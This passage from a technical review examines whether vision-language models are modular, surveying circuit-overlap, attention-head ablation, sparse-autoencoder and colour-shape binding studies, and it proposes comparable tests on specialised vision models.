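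They then kept only the highest-scoring components and gave all the others their activations from the second picture. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference survives:

F = (D with only the circuit intact − D with nothing intact) ÷ (D of the full model − D with nothing intact)

where D is the logit difference. If the full model has a difference of 5, a model with nothing intact has −3, and the circuit has 3.6, then F = 6.6 ÷ 8 = 0.825. For each task, the researchers tried larger and larger circuits and chose the smallest with a faithfulness above 80%. Text circuits contained 7% of the components on average and picture circuits 15%, since pictures take up more positions.

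To measure overlap, they divided the number of components the two circuits shared by the number in at least one of them, then rescaled so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0% and identical circuits score 100%. The average was 18%. They also swapped parts of the circuits, for example by keeping the picture circuit's components at the positions of the question while the model did the text version of the task.

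| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Faithfulness after an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or the list | About 0% | No better than with random components |
| The question | 12% | Stays high |
| The last position, which produces the answer | 38% | Stays high |

The exchange shows that the components chosen for pictures can also process a question about a list, so the model has two sets of components that can do much the same job. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, that is closer to a fractured representation than to a factored one. The low overlap at the question, where the words are the same in both versions, is therefore weaker evidence of modularity than it seems. The overlap may also be misleadingly low, because if two components can replace each other, a minimal circuit needs only one, and a small difference in scores could put one in the picture circuit and the other in the text circuit.

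These tests measure which components suffice for a task. They don't remove either circuit from the intact model, so they can't establish a double dissociation.

The clearest functional difference is in how the models process the picture itself, and it seems to reduce their accuracy. Image tokens resemble the matching text only in later layers, after the question tokens have collected information from them. When Nikankin and colleagues copied the later image vectors back into earlier layers, accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the accuracy gap with text. They chose the best pair of layers for each case, which probably inflates the gain, but doing the same with text usually helped less.

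### Two routes from the picture to the answer

The last position can get information from the picture by attending to the image tokens directly, or the question tokens can collect the information first and pass it on. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that the route depends on the task. The study mainly used Qwen3-VL-4B, and the key results were replicated in larger versions and two other model families.

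The researchers asked the same question about two pictures for which the correct answers differed. While the model processed the first picture, they replaced the question tokens' vectors at every layer with those from its run on the second, so the image tokens matched the first picture's answer and the question tokens matched the second's. The table shows how often the model gave the second picture's answer. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers instead blocked attention to the image from the last position or from the question.

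| Task | Pictures | Followed the question tokens | Last position blocked | Question blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming an object | Photographs | 3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | Shapes | 98% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relation between two objects | Photographs | 91% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position in the frame | Shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position in the frame | Photographs | 90% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

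The model normally named objects by reading the image tokens directly, but blocking that route did not hurt its performance. The question tokens also encoded the object's identity, and the model could use them instead. When the researchers replaced the picture with random noise but kept the question tokens' vectors from the original run, the model still named every shape and 82% of the objects in photographs.

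Blocking the question's access to the image harmed performance on spatial relations much more than on object naming. No block harmed naming while sparing relations, so the double dissociation index would be zero even though the two tasks normally use different routes. Ablation can therefore miss real specialisation when the model has a backup route. If large general models have more room for backup routes than small specialised ones, ablation would understate the large models' modularity.

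Within a task, the route can also depend on the type of image and the question format. To find an object's position in the frame, the model read simple shapes directly but used the question tokens for photographs. It relied more on the question tokens to name objects when asked to choose from a list of options.

### Eight cognitive functions

Other researchers look for individual attention heads with a recognisable function. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (*Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, 2025) used a language model to split 1,409 visual questions into 5,744 smaller steps, which people then checked. Each step has one of eight labels. Three are mainly visual: seeing basic properties such as colour, recognising objects and scenes, and recalling visual knowledge. The other five are understanding text, recalling facts, mathematics, inference and making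 a decision. A question about a medical table might require reading the numbers, recalling a formula, calculating the result and picking an option.

A separate linear classifier was trained for each head and function to predict from the head's output whether the current step had that function's label. Guessing would be right half the time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of the heads reached 90% accuracy, with about 2% each for mathematics and for recognising objects and scenes, and under 1% for each of the other functions. However, each classifier also received the average output of all the heads in the same layer, so a head's score partly reflects the other heads in its layer.

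The researchers then ablated the top 10% of heads for each function by multiplying their output by 0.001. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on the mathematical steps fell to zero, compared with 66% after ablating the same number of random heads. Accuracy on basic visual properties fell to 13%, compared with 71% for random heads. Jiang and colleagues report that ablating the chosen heads reduced accuracy significantly more than ablating random ones in nearly all cases, but about a quarter of their 48 significance tests found no reliable difference.

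Results on two outside benchmarks were also uneven. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers ablated each group of heads. They tested the heads for recognising objects and scenes on OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs, and the heads for mathematics on CLEVR-Math, a set of arithmetic problems about coloured objects.

| Model | OK-VQA, before | OK-VQA, after | CLEVR-Math, before | CLEVR-Math, after |
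|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 | 7 | 94 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 | 55 | 70 | 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 | 44 | 20 | 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 | 53 | 93 | 13 |
| Gemma 3n, 2B | 21 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma 3n, 4B | 20 | 21 | 14 | 13 |

The recognition heads were essential in only one of the six models, and the mathematics heads in two. The strong results from Qwen2.5-VL-3B therefore don't generalise even to the larger model of the same family.

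Ablating the heads for one function generally damaged that function more than ablating another function's heads did. This is good evidence of selectivity, but not of a double dissociation. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ablating the heads for recalling facts left the model able to do only 17% of the mathematical steps it had previously got right. This may be partly because the calculations used formulas that the model had to recall in an earlier step. If so, recall and mathematics, like edges and shapes, are a poor pair for testing double dissociation because one depends on the other.

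In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the specialised heads served more than one function. Those functions might still be separate within a head. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* reports that in language models, syntax and meaning separate into different subspaces even though the same units take part in both.

All of these heads belong to the language model inside the VLM. Ablations in the text-only Qwen2.5-32B gave similarly selective results, so the specialisation may come from training on text and have little to do with how broad the system's visual training was.

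### Flipping the heads that write colour words

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) identified heads by the words they promote. A language model's final step contains a direction for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The further the last vector extends along the direction for "pink", the more likely the model is to write "pink".

To score a head for colour, the researchers recorded its output for many images, averaged over the image tokens. An algorithm then picked the colour word whose direction best matched these outputs, subtracted the part that this direction explained, and repeated this on the remainder, typically for 50 rounds. The head's score is the share of the variance in its outputs that the chosen directions together explain. If the variance is 10 at first and 4 remains after the last round, the score is 0.6.

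They then reversed the sign of the highest-scoring heads' outputs. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing 16 heads, about 1.6% of the total, removed almost all colour words from the model's captions. "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater." Reversing different sets of 16 heads did the same for words about feelings and words about quantity. A standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value, and reversing random heads from the same layers had much less effect on the targeted words. Multiplying the outputs of 32 chosen heads by five made the targeted kind of word over 60% more common.

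Reversing a head is more drastic than ablating it. If a head adds 2 to the score for "pink", ablating it lowers the score by 2 and reversing it lowers the score by 4. The model may avoid colour words because the reversed heads lower the scores for those words, even if it could have produced them without those heads. The experiment also tests only what the model writes, so the model might still detect the colour. A researcher could check this by asking it whether the sweater matches the dog's collar.

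Basile and colleagues came closer to showing a double dissociation in image classification. They chose 16 heads for each of six datasets and tested how reversing each set affected performance on all six. Reversing the heads chosen for one dataset harmed performance more on related datasets than on unrelated ones. The two digit datasets shared many heads, as did the two datasets of satellite and aerial images. Reversing the digit heads also harmed the recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. This is the right design, and the damage was selective in several directions. But the researchers chose the heads for the class names they promote, so the separation may again reflect the vocabulary of the answers.

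### Heads in the image encoder

Studies of the vision encoder give more direct evidence of how a model processes images. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) labelled 64 attention heads in the late layers of a CLIP image encoder by finding the short descriptions that explained most of the variation in each head's output. Some heads had a clear theme, such as counting or location. The labels worked well enough to retrieve images that shared a particular property, which shows that the heads were selective.

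*Dyslexify* (2025) goes further by switching off the heads that CLIP uses to read. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone sticks a written word on an object and the model names the word instead of the object. The paper identifies the heads responsible in five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They are 8 of the 144 heads in the base model and 26 of the 576 in the largest. In the two smallest models, disabling them cut accuracy by about 30 percentage points on a task that involves choosing from a short list the word that appears in a picture. This shows that the encoder needs these heads for reading, but it isn't a double dissociation.

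Researchers have extended this way of analysing heads to encoders other than CLIP, according to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), so it is one of the few methods here that they could readily apply to vision-only models.

### Features that respond to pictures or to captions

CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so one might expect a feature such as "surfboard" to be active for both. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested this with SAEs trained on 600,000 image and caption vectors from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They gave each feature a modality score:

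modality score = average activation on images ÷ (average activation on images + average activation on captions)

A score of 1 means the feature is active only for images, 0 only for captions, and 0.5 equally for both. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. Weighting features by their average activation made this pattern stronger.

That weighting matters because, in an SAE with 4,096 features, the 512 most active accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Those 512 were also much more consistent when the researchers retrained the SAE on SigLIP 2 from five random starting points. The average similarity between matched features was 0.92 for the top 512 and 0.16 for the whole dictionary.

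A feature can be active only for images without pointing in an image-specific direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction to guess whether a vector came from an image or a caption. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The SAE's cutoff can explain the mismatch. With a cutoff of 0.48, a feature would be active for a photograph of a surfboard that scores 0.50 but not for a matching caption that scores 0.45, although the two scores hardly differ.

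Separate image and caption features can still work together. The bridge score measures how strongly an image feature i and a caption feature j are linked:

bridge score = average over matching pairs of (activation of i on the image × activation of j on the caption) × cosine of the angle between their directions

If the average product is 0.4 and the cosine is 0.6, the bridge score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The score is zero if the two features are never active together on a matching pair or if their directions are perpendicular. An image feature for surfboards had high bridge scores with a cluster of related caption features.

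Later work suggests that the SAE creates part of the split. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) added a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar feature activations. On artificial data with features that were identical in both modalities, an ordinary SAE scored 0.29 for matching the features' real pattern of activity, while theirs scored 0.52. When the shared features differed between modalities, the two SAEs did equally well, so the reward didn't seem to invent shared features.

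In real encoders, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that features active for both modalities carried all of the information that matches images to captions. Removing the single-modality features brought the image and caption vectors together without harming performance. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) found that training the autoencoder differently produced more shared features, so the share of single-modality features depends partly on the autoencoder's training as well as on the encoder.

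### A double dissociation that is almost automatic

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, sorted CLIP's features with a similar measure, the modality dominance score. For each matching image-caption pair, they divided a feature's activation on the image by the sum of its activations on both, then averaged the results across pairs. They called a feature image-dominant if its score was more than one standard deviation above the mean across features, text-dominant if it was more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise.

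These boundaries are relative to the distribution of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of features will count as image-dominant and about 16% as text-dominant, even if every score lies between 0.49 and 0.51. The size of each group is therefore weak evidence of how divided the encoder is.

Yan and colleagues also removed each group of features and measured the average probability assigned to the correct gender for pictures and descriptions of people.

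| Input | All features | Without image-dominant | Without text-dominant | Without random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.834 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| Descriptions | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.639 | 0.699 |

This has the form of a double dissociation. The double dissociation index for these probabilities is 0.049 − 0.006 = 0.043, compared with 0.278 for the motion-and-colour networks. But the result follows largely from how the researchers chose the groups, because removing a feature that is hardly ever active for descriptions can't affect them much, whatever the feature represents.

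This separation is also possible only in a multimodal system, because a model that never receives text, such as a crack detector, can't develop separate features for pictures and captions. Counting this separation in VLMs' favour would reward them for having a second kind of input. A fair comparison needs functions that both kinds of model perform on images.

### Binding a colour to a shape

One such function is matching each colour to its object, which CLIP often fails to do. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on an image of a red square and a green circle, and traced which parts of the image contributed to its match with "a green square". Both objects contributed, although neither is a green square.

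The paper blames neurons that respond to several features. To test this, it used 500 simple pictures of shapes with 16 features (five shapes, six colours and five positions). For each of 24,576 neurons, the researchers took the 30 pictures that activated it most and calculated each feature's share of all the features in them. They kept the 1,000 neurons with the most uneven shares and scored every pair of features:

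score for red and square = sum over neurons of (red's share + square's share)

Pairs with higher scores tended to lie closer together in CLIP's output, and a simple classifier confused them more often. The researchers describe the correlation as weak, and they didn't ablate or change any neurons to test whether it was causal.

The score is also flawed because it adds the two shares. A neuron with shares of 0.3 for red and 0.3 for square contributes 0.6, but so does a neuron with 0.6 for red and none for square. The total therefore measures how prominent the two features are among the selected neurons, not how often they share a neuron. Multiplying the shares would measure overlap more closely.

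Even reliable evidence of binding failures wouldn't show that CLIP lacks modularity. Suppose colour and shape have perfectly separate directions and the encoder adds up the features it sees. Then

red square and green circle = red + square + green + circle = green square and red circle

The model combines colour and shape features without recording which belong together, so both pictures have the same representation and the model can't distinguish them. Separating colour from shape more cleanly would not fix this. CLIP could therefore have the partly perpendicular structure that Uselis and colleagues found and still make these errors.

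### Running the same tests on a specialised model

None of these studies of circuits, routes, cognitive heads, SAE features or binding applied its measure to a specialised vision model. The nearest equivalent is a study by Dobs and colleagues, which ablated face and object filters in a supervised network and measured the damage to both tasks. It used different units and functions, so its results can't be ranked against those from VLMs.

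Several of the measures could be adapted:

| Measure | What a vision-only model would need |
|---|---|
| Circuit overlap | Two visual tasks in place of the picture and text versions |
| Route to the answer | No direct equivalent, because there are no question tokens |
| Classifiers for cognitive heads | Images grouped by the visual function they require |
| Head Pursuit | Directions from the classification head in place of word directions |
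| Modality, bridge and dominance scores | No equivalent |
| Score for features that share neurons | The same pictures of shapes |

Measuring circuit overlap is probably the best place to start. Researchers could train one ViT only on faces and objects, take a CLIP encoder of the same size, and give both a small readout for each task. They could then find equally faithful face and object circuits in each model. Removing each circuit in turn would test for a double dissociation, and patching between images would help show whether a backup had hidden that dissociation.
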